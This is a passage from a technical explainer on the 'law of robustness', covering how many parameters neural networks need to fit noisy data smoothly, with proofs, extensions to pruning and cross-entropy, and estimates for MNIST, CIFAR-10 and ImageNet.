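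A smooth fit requires log N to be at least about nd/L². Substituting the size of the net and solving for L gives

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log(48WJ/\varepsilon)}}$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the law for random labels.

The same inequality explains why memorizing smoothly takes d times as many parameters as memorizing alone. A function with L = √d fits random labels with a chance of about exp(−n), so a class needs about exp(n) functions, or n parameters, to contain a fit. A function with L = 1 has a chance of about exp(−nd), so the class needs about exp(nd) functions, or nd parameters.

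### Why a fit below the noise must follow the noise

Real labels are not pure noise, and networks rarely fit them exactly. To cover these cases, the full proof separates each label into a predictable part and a random part. Let g(x) be the average label for input x, and let z_i = y_i − g(x_i) be the noise in the label of training point i. If h_i = f(x_i) − g(x_i) is the amount by which the model departs from g, its squared error on that point is

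$$\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 = h_i^2-2z_ih_i+z_i^2$$

Now average this over the training set. The left side is at most σ² − ε, because the model fits below the noise. On the right, the average of z_i² is very likely to be at least σ² − ε/4, and the average of h_i² cannot be negative. Rearranging gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,h_i\;\ge\;\frac{3\varepsilon}{8}$$

The model can get its training error below the noise level only by predicting above g where the noise is positive and below g where it is negative. In the example with 10% of labels wrong, this means moving towards the wrong labels.

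Two parts of this correlation are negligible. The function g is fixed before the noise, so the average of z_i g(x_i) is close to zero. Multiplying the average of f over all inputs by the average noise also gives a value close to zero. Most of the correlation must therefore come from the variation of f around its average.

Isoperimetry limits this variation to about L/√d, leaving out the constant c. Multiplying it by noise of typical size σ and averaging over n independent points gives a typical correlation of about σL/√(nd). For one fixed function, the chance of a correlation of order ε then falls off roughly as

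$$\exp\!\Big(-\text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon^2\,nd}{\sigma^2L^2}\Big)$$

Summing these probabilities over the net and solving for L gives the bound with the factor ε/σ. In the conference version, Bubeck and Sellke used the noise's maximum size, 2, instead of its typical size. The exponent there is −ε²nd/(6,561cL²), which leads to the factor ε.

The proof extends to a mixture of distributions with one change. A smooth function can have a different average on each component, so the noise has to nearly cancel within every component. This is likely as long as most components contain enough data points, which is why the theorem limits the number of components.

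### Bump functions that nearly reach the bound

The bound would be less interesting if every smooth fit needed far more than nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke showed that nd is nearly enough by placing a bump at every training point:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,b\big(\|x-x_i\|\big)$$

The function b equals 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 as the distance grows. At each training point, only that point's bump contributes, so f gives exactly the right label.

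The slope is easiest to calculate for a cone that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of ½. If the training points are at least 1 apart, the cones do not overlap, and f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Specifying f takes d coordinates and one label for each training point, or n(d + 1) parameters. The law requires about nd parameters for this smoothness, so the two counts agree up to constant and logarithmic factors.

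With fewer parameters, the same construction works in a lower dimension. Project all inputs onto a fixed subspace of dimension m, and place the bumps there. Each training point now needs only m coordinates, so p is about nm. The projection shortens the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d), so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper by the same factor. The Lipschitz constant becomes

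$$L\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

which again matches the law. For 10,000 points in 1,024 dimensions, leaving out a constant factor in the last column, the construction gives:

| Dimension of the subspace | Parameters | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.3 million | 1 |
| 256 | 2.6 million | 2 |
| 64 | 0.65 million | 4 |
| 16 | 0.17 million | 8 |

Dividing the number of parameters by four doubles the Lipschitz constant. The construction stops working when m falls to about log n, because the projection then brings some points too close together. At that point, the number of parameters is only slightly larger than n.

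These functions show that no general theorem can give a much higher bound, but they are not ordinary neural networks. Shmalo constructed a two-layer ReLU network with 2n neurons that fits n well-separated points on the sphere with a Lipschitz constant below 5. This settles the question, up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with about one neuron per data point. For two-layer networks with k neurons, where k is far smaller than n, the best ReLU construction by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj has a Lipschitz constant of order n log(d)/k, while the conjectured minimum is √(n/k). A particular architecture may therefore need more parameters than the law requires, and gradient descent may not find a smooth solution even when one exists.

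### Depth and the size of the weights

Depth enters the theorem through J, the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. Consider a network with D layers, inputs of length at most 1 and activation functions with slope at most 1. Suppose no layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector by more than a factor of B, where B is greater than 1. A small change in one matrix can then grow by a factor of B in each of the other layers, so

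$$J\;\le\;\sqrt{D}\,B^{D-1}$$

The logarithm of J is about D log B. The net for a deep network is therefore larger, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For 20 layers, the lower bound is about 4.5 times weaker than for a shallow network with the same number of parameters. In a convolutional network, p counts each shared weight once, however many positions it applies to. Sharing increases J, but only the logarithm of J matters.

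The calculation is simpler for a network stored in a file, because it doesn't involve J. If each of the p parameters takes b bits, the network can compute at most 2^(bp) functions, so the finite version of the theorem applies directly, with log N at most 0.69bp. For 8-bit weights, this is 5.5p at any depth. The number of bits in the file therefore limits how smoothly a network can fit noisy data, and using fewer bits per weight tightens the limit just as using fewer weights does.

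The same reasoning explains why the weights must be bounded. A real number of unlimited size can encode any amount of information. One could list a vast number of smooth functions in advance and use a single parameter to pick one. Such a model has p = 1, but for almost any set of training labels it contains a smooth function that fits them.

Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that works this way. They first removed thin strips of the sphere where any coordinate is close to zero, which left 2^d regions, one for each pattern of coordinate signs. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label these regions with +1 and −1, and each labeling is fitted by some function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2). By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, a two-layer network with a suitable activation function can represent any of these functions. Bubeck and Sellke combined all the activation functions into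 a single complicated one and added a third layer, in which one adjustable parameter selects the function.

If the number of training points, n, is at most 2^d/100, most points are alone in their region. Some value of the parameter then gives the right label for at least three quarters of the points. If the law held without a limit on the parameter's size, then with p = 1 it would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd). When n is close to 2^d/100, this bound grows exponentially with d, far faster than d^(3/2).

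The selecting parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d), which has more than 300,000 digits when d is only 20. The theorem still holds, because log W is then about 0.69 × 2^d, which cancels the advantage of having one parameter. Phones do not store weights this large, so the counterexample matters for the mathematics but not for compact classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke did not find a similar example that uses ReLU.

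Shmalo's proof shows that two-layer ReLU networks cannot use huge weights in this way. Each neuron creates a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a crease. A two-layer network with Lipschitz constant L can therefore be rewritten with weights of limited size, however large its original weights were.

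### Sparse networks, pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights from a network by setting them to zero. Suppose s of the p weights remain. If someone chose which weights to keep before seeing the data, the pruned network is a model with s parameters, and the law applies with s in place of p. But people usually prune a network after training it, so the choice of weights may depend on the data.

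To cover this case, the proof counts every possible choice. The number of ways to keep s weights out of p is at most (ep/s)^s, where e ≈ 2.72. Each choice needs its own net, so the logarithm of the total number of functions is at most

$$s\left(\log\frac{48WJ}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{ep}{s}\right)$$

The sparse form of the law follows:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{s}}$$

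The size p of the original network appears only inside a logarithm. Suppose pruning keeps 5% of the weights, and log(48WJ/ε) is 20. Each remaining weight then contributes 20, plus about 4 for the choice of which weights to keep. The pruned network therefore counts as having 20% more weights than it has, which is 6% as many as the original. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 4.1 times as high as the original network's, compared with √20 ≈ 4.5 times if the choice of weights added nothing.

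*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) refined this count. Its effective number of parameters is the expected number of non-zero weights, up to a logarithmic factor, plus the mutual information between the data and the mask (the record of which weights remain). The mutual information measures how much the mask reveals about the data, and it is zero if the mask was chosen without looking at the data. When 5% of the weights remain, it is at most about 5.7 bits per remaining weight, a maximum that corresponds to the worst case Bubeck and Sellke allowed for.

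Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ in capacity. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how many noisy training examples sparse networks could memorize, using random Gaussian data, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Networks pruned using full training memorized more than equally sparse networks pruned before training. So pruning after training has an advantage, but only the logarithmic one that the sparse form of the law already includes.

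Distillation trains a small student network to imitate a large teacher. The teacher's outputs may guide the student to better weights than ordinary training would find, but the student can still compute only the functions that its own architecture allows. The law holds for all of these functions at once, with high probability over the training data, so the same lower bound applies to a student with p parameters however it was trained. Neither pruning nor distillation, then, weakens the bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

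This conclusion concerns the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, and a trained network's constant may be well above that. If a large network is ten times steeper than its bound requires, pruning it to 5% of its weights could leave its smoothness unchanged without contradicting the theorem. A small network trained in the ordinary way may also be much steeper than it has to be, so training it with a teacher could make it smoother.

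The conclusion also applies only to small networks that fit the original noisy labels below the noise level. A teacher's outputs can be less noisy than those labels. A student that learns the predictable part of the teacher's answers without reproducing the wrong labels in the training set has a training error near σ². The gap ε is then close to zero, so the law barely limits how smooth the student can be.

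## How far the law of robustness applies to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law of robustness for squared error, bounded weights and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Classifiers that run on phones and photographs meet these conditions only loosely. Later work has relaxed several of the conditions, but the resulting bounds are usually weaker. The number of parameters the law seems to require for CIFAR-10 varies by a factor of 100, depending on how one measures the dimension of an image.

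### Inputs without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant over most inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. No two inputs are then more than 2 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L. This weaker fact takes the place of isoperimetry in the proof, and the factor d disappears from the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits ε below the noise satisfies

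$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{32}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p\,\ln(36WJ/\varepsilon)+\ln(2/\delta)}}$$

where W and J again measure the range of the parameters and the output's sensitivity to them.

Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some data. They cite networks with a million parameters that can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But a lower bound can't show that n parameters are enough, and this one excludes very little. According to Peter, the same team showed that a model needs about nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to fit below the noise at all. If the parameter count p is at least nε², then ε√(n/p) is at most 1. The bound therefore never requires a Lipschitz constant much above 1 for any model that can fit the data.

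The paper presents its √(n/p) bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for bounded weights. But each neuron has about d parameters, so this bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d.

Wu, Huang and Zhang's second theorem holds for models with any number of parameters. As n points fill a d-dimensional ball, neighbouring points are only about n^(−1/d) apart, and noise can give them different labels. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order εn^(1/d). They call this "the curse of big data" and suggest removing examples or adding input dimensions when a dataset is very large for its dimension.

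For photographs, this lower bound on the slope hardly rises with the amount of data. With 50,000 images, n^(1/d) is 1.004 if d is 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and 1.43 if d is 30. With 500 million images, it is 1.007 for d = 3,072 and 1.95 for d = 30. The theorem multiplies n^(1/d) by less than ε/768, so the guaranteed slope is close to zero in every case.

Peter kept the factor d with a condition between these two extremes. Under isoperimetry, the probability of a deviation of size t falls like exp(−t²). Peter's condition requires it to fall only like exp(−t), which admits inputs with heavier tails. The original bound then holds if Q ≤ 61n, where Q is roughly p times log(48WJ/ε). For 50,000 images and a logarithm of 20, this allows about 150,000 parameters, and MobileNetV2 has 15 times that number. Above the limit, Peter's guarantee weakens by a factor of order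 √(n/Q), which is about 1/30 for MobileNetV2.

### Cross-entropy and decision boundaries

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy over several classes instead of squared error on a single output. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extended the law to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes both. Each comes from a convex function φ. For a label y and a prediction q, the loss is

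$$D_\varphi(y,q)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(q)-\nabla\varphi(q)\cdot(y-q)$$

Choosing φ(y) = ‖y‖² gives squared error, and φ(y) = Σ yᵢ log yᵢ gives cross-entropy. For every loss in the family, the best prediction is the average label for that input, which for a classifier means the true class probabilities. Fitting below the noise therefore still means reaching a training loss lower than the expected loss of predicting those probabilities.

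With K outputs, the new bound is of order (ε/K)√(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms. Increasing the number of classes from the ten in CIFAR-10 to the 1,000 in ImageNet makes the bound 100 times weaker. The cross-entropy version also requires every class to have some minimum probability for every image. For example, a clear photograph of a ship must have some chance of being labelled "frog", which random labelling errors could provide.

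Rescaling the logits also changes a classifier's Lipschitz constant without changing its answers. *The Price of Robustness* avoids this problem by measuring the average distance S from an input to the nearest input that the classifier answers differently. It considers two classes and a model that can compute only finitely many functions, such as a network with 8-bit weights. If the training error is below the lowest achievable test error by ε, then S is at most of order

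$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

where p is now the logarithm of the number of functions. (A second term, of order 1/√d, takes over when p is close to n.) A classifier that overfits with too few parameters must have its decision boundary close to typical inputs.

The same study trained fully connected networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. The average distance to the boundary rose with width and then levelled off, though test accuracy was only about 50%. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger networks were more robust after ordinary training. Its tests used PGD and AutoAttack, and included checks that the attacks had not failed for known technical reasons. Both results are in the direction the law predicts, but the protection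 can be very small, as it was for the ordinarily trained wide ResNet of 2017.

### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem implies the conjecture for two-layer networks with bounded weights, up to logarithmic factors. Hisham Husain withdrew *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* in March 2021, a month after posting it, because its main result did not resolve the conjecture as claimed.

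Shmalo removed the limit on the weights for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. This is difficult because no finite set of weight settings can come close to every setting in an unlimited range. But very large weights can still produce a function that changes gradually. For example, the neurons 1,000,001 × ReLU(u·x − t) and −1,000,000 × ReLU(u·x − t) add up to a single ReLU(u·x − t). Both bend along the flat surface u·x = t, and their bends nearly cancel.

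In the proof, Shmalo first merges all neurons that bend along the same surface. Near a point that lies on only one surface, every other neuron is linear, so the merged neuron's coefficient equals the change in slope there. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, this change is at most 2L. Shmalo calls this limit on the coefficients rigidity.

The proof can then cover the functions themselves. For m neurons, the logarithm of the size of the net is of order md log(md(2 + L)/η), where η is the spacing of the net, and the original weights do not appear. The rest of the argument follows Bubeck and Sellke and gives

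$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\big(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

for ReLU networks. A variant counts distinct bending surfaces instead of neurons, so a network with 10,000 neurons that share 100 surfaces is as limited as one with 100 neurons.

This argument fails for smooth activations. As h shrinks, the slope of [ψ(z + h) − ψ(z)]/h stays bounded, while its two coefficients, 1/h and −1/h, grow without limit. The result also covers only two-layer networks, so it matters little for compact classifiers, which have dozens of layers.

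### From smoothness to robust test error

The law relates training error to smoothness, whereas benchmarks measure accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made progress on it for squared error and perturbations of Euclidean length up to ρ.

Suppose a model has Lipschitz constant L and a clean training error of at most σ² − ε. An attack can move its output by at most Lρ, so its training error under attack is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². Its expected test error is at least σ² even without an attack, because no model can predict the noise in new labels. Under attack, the test error therefore exceeds the training error by at least

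$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\big)^2$$

In the earlier example, 10% of two-class labels are wrong, so σ² = 0.36. Suppose the model fits every label exactly, with L = 5 and ρ = 0.05. Its training error under attack is then at most 0.06 while its test error is at least 0.36, so a smooth model that memorizes wrong labels must also overfit under attack.

More and colleagues combined this gap with a statistical limit on how far smooth functions can overfit n examples. Over all smooth functions, the resulting lower bound on L is of order n^(1/d), the same as Wu, Huang and Zhang's. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on ρ and levels off at order 1/ρ with enough data. This second bound is informative only if ε exceeds 2Cn^(−1/d), where C is an unspecified constant that depends on d. With 50,000 images and d = 30, n^(−1/d) is 0.70, so C would have to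 be below about 0.7. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so neither determines how large a network must be for robust test accuracy.

### The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiment, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative. MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced the pixel count with an effective dimension. They cite two studies that put it slightly above 10 for MNIST. Using a range of 15 to 150, they predicted that a robust network needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiment, robust accuracy jumped to about 90% at 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached 95% at 3 × 10⁶. The old rule of one parameter per training example would have predicted a number on the order of 10⁴.

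The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the prediction leaves out the factor ε/σ. Bubeck and Sellke suggest a noise level of a couple of per cent on MNIST. If σ² is 0.02 and the network fits the labels exactly, then ε is also 0.02 and (ε/σ)² is 0.02. Including this factor cuts the predicted parameter count fifty-fold, to between 18,000 and 180,000. The lower prediction is still consistent with the experiment, since the law gives only a minimum, but it no longer explains why the jump came at 200,000.

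The law also doesn't predict such a jump. The parameter count only quadruples between the second and third networks, which halves the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that training causes at least part of the collapse.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 1.4 × 10⁷ images with about 2 × 10⁵ values each, and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller. They estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

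Fourteen million is the size of the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 20,000 classes. Robust ImageNet classifiers usually train on the 1,000-class subset, which has about 1.28 million images. The dimension is also much higher than the estimate of about 40 for ImageNet in one of the two studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST. Changing these two inputs gives very different predictions:

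| Training images | Effective dimension | Predicted parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion |
| 1.28 million | 700 to 7,000 | 0.9 to 9 billion |
| 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 51 million |

The last prediction is only about twice the size of ResNet-50. A dimension above 40 may be justified because isoperimetry depends on scale as well as dimension. A 40-dimensional sphere of radius 0.2 behaves like a sphere of radius 1 in 40/0.2² = 1,000 dimensions. Nobody has measured the corresponding scale for photographs well enough to choose between the rows.

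### Three CIFAR-10 networks

The same calculation for CIFAR-10 uses n = 50,000. The estimates for MNIST and ImageNet suggest an effective dimension between 10 and 40, so the table uses 30 as a rough guess. It also includes 300, to allow a tenfold margin like the one in the MNIST estimate. The last three columns give √(nd/p), with every constant, logarithm and noise factor set to 1:

| Dimension d | nd | MobileNetV2 (2.30 million) | ResNet-18 (11.17 million) | WideResNet-70-16 (267 million) |
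|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 154 million | 8.2 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 15 million | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 1.5 million | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

A network needs nd parameters for a Lipschitz constant near 1, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data. Only the largest network has that many if d is the pixel count, but even MobileNetV2 has enough if d is 30.

The ratio between two networks' bounds does not depend on the dimension. MobileNetV2's bound is 2.2 times ResNet-18's and 10.8 times WideResNet-70-16's. Depth changes these ratios, because the version of the law for deep networks divides the bound by the square root of the number of layers. MobileNetV2 has about 53 layers and ResNet-18 has 18, so with this correction MobileNetV2's bound is only 1.3 times ResNet-18's. But Bubeck and Sellke showed that the depth factor nearly disappears if the product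 of the layers' maximum stretching factors stays moderate, so the right ratio depends on the trained weights.

The pixel count may be too large a dimension to use for real images. The full bound is √(nd/(cp)), where c is the isoperimetry constant, so it depends on d/c, not on d alone. Isoperimetry limits the variance of any function with Lipschitz constant 1 to 4c/d. If images are scaled so that their average squared distance from the mean image is 1, and overall brightness accounts for a quarter of the variation between them, then brightness, scaled to have Lipschitz constant 1, has variance 1/4. So d/c can be at most 16. Treating photographs as a mixture of bright and dark groups could raise this limit, but each group would then need enough images of its own.

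CIFAR-10 is also too small for the theorems to apply with their published constants. For a mixture of ten distributions and 99% confidence, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem requires at least about 900,000/ε² training examples. Peter's version for a single distribution requires about 30,000/ε², which CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images satisfy only if ε is at least 0.78. In a two-class problem, an ε that large would require more than a quarter of the labels to be wrong. The table therefore shows how the bound scales, but its entries are not proven minimums for these networks.

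### How smooth a network has to be

The usual benchmarks also don't require a Lipschitz constant as low as 1. The table is for images scaled to a typical length of 1. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so this scaling divides all distances by 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9 and reduces the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 0.036. If a two-class network with Lipschitz constant L outputs +1 or −1 at every clean image and switches class at 0, its safe radius is at least 1/L. Any L up to about 28 is therefore low enough to guarantee robustness within the budget.

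The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74, or 0.126 after scaling, so a Lipschitz constant of 8 is enough. Even with the pixel count as the dimension, √(nd/p) falls to 28 at about 200,000 parameters and to 8 at about 2.4 million. MobileNetV2 has far more parameters than the first count and slightly fewer than the second. The bound on average distance in *The Price of Robustness* gives a similar result. With its constants set to 1, it allows MobileNetV2 an average distance of 1.7 in ordinary pixel units, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

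The ℓ∞ comparison has a further weakness, because the law concerns the Euclidean norm. For any function,

$$\mathrm{Lip}_2(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(f)\;\le\;\sqrt d\;\mathrm{Lip}_2(f)$$

where the subscript gives the norm used to measure changes in the input. A function that reads one pixel has the same constant in both norms. One that adds up all the pixels with equal weights has an ℓ∞ constant √d ≈ 55 times as large. Every lower bound for the Euclidean norm therefore also holds for ℓ∞, but it may be up to 55 times too low. In the other direction, a network can resist every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 and still fail against a change of the same Euclidean length concentrated on a few pixels, so it may not need a Euclidean constant as low as 8. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the law for ℓ∞ but do not prove one.

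Label noise also loosens the bound. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in the most-cited datasets are mislabelled or inaccurate. In a two-class problem with that error rate, σ² is 0.13, and a network that fits every label has ε/σ = 0.36. This reduces the required number of parameters to about an eighth. For a Lipschitz constant of 1 at the pixel dimension, the number falls from 154 million to 20 million.

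### Steepness away from the data

A high Lipschitz constant does not imply low robust accuracy, because the constant is the function's steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs unlike any real image. Suppose all inputs of one class lie below −1 on a line and all inputs of the other lie above +1. A function whose output rises from −1 to +1 over an interval of width 0.01 around zero has a Lipschitz constant of 200, but it still classifies every input correctly under any perturbation smaller than 0.99.

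Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law depends on measuring smoothness by the maximum slope, or Lipschitz constant. A function can fit noisy labels with an exponentially small average squared slope, so there is no similar trade-off between size and average smoothness. When they applied the law to Mądry and colleagues' results, they assumed that a low robust test error implies a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. The example on the line violates this assumption because its robust test error is low but its Lipschitz constant is not small.

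Having enough parameters also does not guarantee a smooth fit. According to Peter, Bombari and colleagues (2023) compared two simplified neural network models, using a different measure of sensitivity. The first, which trains only the weights that combine a fixed set of random features, is not robust at any size. The second, a linear approximation of neural network training, can become robust once it has about nd parameters.

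### Networks that do not fit the noise

The law of robustness applies only to networks whose training error is below σ², the noise level in the labels. Early stopping can keep the error above that level. Many small networks, such as the simple ResNet of 2017, stay above it even without early stopping, because they can't fit their training data well under attack.

Synthetic images provide a test on a much larger scale. They increase n a thousandfold or more, which should make a smooth fit far harder if the network still fits below the noise. The table compares √(nd/p) at the pixel dimension with measured AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

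| Network | Parameters | Training images | √(nd/p) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50,000 | 0.76 | 57.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million | 24 | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 108 | 71.59% |

From the first row to the second, √(nd/p) grows 32-fold, but robust accuracy rises by 13.5 points. Some of the rise comes from a better training recipe. The third network has less than a third as many parameters as the second and was trained on six times as many images, yet it is slightly more robust. A smaller effective dimension would lower all three values by the same factor, so it can't explain the mismatch.

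The law does not apply to these networks because they do not fit their training data below the noise level. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, almost every synthetic image appeared only once. When a network is first trained on an image, it has not yet memorized the label, so its loss on that image is in effect a test loss, which on average cannot be lower than the noise level. Memorizing individual labels gains the network little when most of the images it is trained on are new.

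Small networks still do worse than large ones in this setting, because more images do not make up for their limited size. The law of robustness can't explain this gap, because it concerns how many parameters a network needs to memorize noise smoothly. Explaining the gap requires knowing how many parameters a robust classifier needs even when every label is correct.

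## How many parameters robust fitting and robust generalization need

The law of robustness limits how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels. Another group of theorems assumes that every label is correct and counts the parameters a network needs to give the right answer everywhere in a ball around each training point, a task called robust memorization. A few million parameters may be enough for this on a training set like CIFAR-10. For robust accuracy on new inputs, the worst-case counts grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. (Below, ε is again the perturbation budget, N the number of training points and d the number of values in an input.)

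### Memorizing single points

When no attacker perturbs the inputs, a network can fit any labels on N training points with about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) cites a 2021 construction that does this with a network only 12 units wide but extremely deep.

No general construction can use fewer parameters, because the VC dimension sets a lower bound. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and H layers is at most about PH, and so at most about P², since a network cannot have more layers than parameters. A network that can fit every labelling of N points has a VC dimension of at least N, so P must be at least about √N. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224, although a single neuron that reads every pixel value adds another 3,072 weights.

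A network with 224 parameters would need very precise weights to store 50,000 arbitrary two-class labels. The labels contain 50,000 bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 224 bits. With the 8-bit weights common on phones, storing 50,000 arbitrary labels takes at least 6,250 parameters for two classes and about 20,800 for ten.

### The robustness ratio

Let s be the smallest distance between two training points with different labels. Balls of radius ε around those two points stay apart only if ε is less than s/2. The robustness ratio compares the two lengths:

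$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon}{s/2}=\frac{2\varepsilon}{s}$$

Robust memorization is possible for ρ between 0 and 1. Doubling every input value doubles both ε and s, so ρ and the number of parameters required stay the same.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured s in the ℓ∞ norm for four image datasets. The last column follows from their distances:

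| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.30 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.81 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some pixel value. The usual perturbation budget is 8 levels and half the minimum distance is 27, so ρ is 8/27. Test images are about as far from training images of other classes, with a minimum distance of about 56 levels, or 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST budget that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017, 0.3 on the same scale, gives a much higher ρ.

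The minimum depends on a single pair of images, so one duplicate with conflicting labels would make s zero and robust memorization impossible. The SVHN distance excludes three examples that were either such duplicates or very noisy. *OCCAM* (2024) reports no conflicting duplicates in CIFAR-10, three among 20,000 CIFAR-100 images and eight among 40,000 ImageNet images.

These measurements give only a weak lower bound on ρ for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Two images that differ by at most 0.212 in every value are at most 0.212 × √3072 ≈ 11.8 apart in Euclidean distance, so the Euclidean ρ is at least 0.085. It could be much higher, because another pair of images may be closer in Euclidean distance.

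### How two balls can fix many labels

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that robust memorization takes more capacity than ordinary memorization when the balls nearly touch (ρ close to 1). An architecture that can robustly fit every labelling of every such set of N points in the Euclidean norm has a VC dimension of at least about Nd/2.

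The proof uses a tight cluster of d points around a centre c, with one point a tiny step from c along each coordinate axis. For any choice of labels y₁, …, y_d, each +1 or −1, the plane through c perpendicular to the vector (y₁, …, y_d) separates the positive points from the negative ones. Two large balls, one on each side and almost touching the plane, have nearly flat surfaces close to the cluster, so one can contain all the positive points and the other all the negative ones. A network that labels both balls correctly therefore labels all d points correctly. With N balls, arranged in N/2 pairs far from each other, the network can produce every labelling of Nd/2 points.

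Since a network with P parameters has a VC dimension of at most about P², it needs about √(Nd) parameters, or 12,400 for CIFAR-10. This figure assumes the network can have as many layers as parameters. With a fixed number of layers H, the VC dimension is only about PH, so the network needs about Nd/H parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about 8.5 million parameters for 18 layers, compared with 2,800 for ordinary memorization at the same depth.

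Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how this argument weakens as ρ falls. They put the centres of the two balls at (y₁, …, y_k) and its mirror image, which are 2√k apart. The k unit vectors serve as the points to label, and each is √(k − 1) from the centre on its own side. The balls reach these points if

$$\rho\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}$$

Two balls can fix three labels once the ratio ρ reaches 0.82, ten once it reaches 0.95, and all 3,072 once it exceeds 0.9998. The general bound on the number of parameters is of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 0.3, this is only about 5% higher than √N, so the VC dimension gives almost no reason to expect robustness to require more parameters at that ratio.

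### Why the first layer has to be wide

Kim and colleagues found a much stronger requirement at moderate ρ by analysing the first layer. In their simplest example, the d + 1 training points are the origin, which is red, and the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d, which are blue. Without an attacker, one neuron can separate the colours by checking whether the coordinates sum to more than ½. Red and blue points are 1 apart, so each ball has radius ρ/2.

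Suppose the first layer has m neurons, with m less than d. It multiplies the input by a matrix with m rows, so the input can move in some directions without changing any neuron's output. These directions form the matrix's null space. If a step in the null space leads from a point in the red ball to a point in a blue one, the network gives both points the same output and must misclassify one of them. The possible steps from the red ball to the ball around e_j fill a ball of radius ρ around e_j. The null space must therefore be at least ρ away from every e_j.

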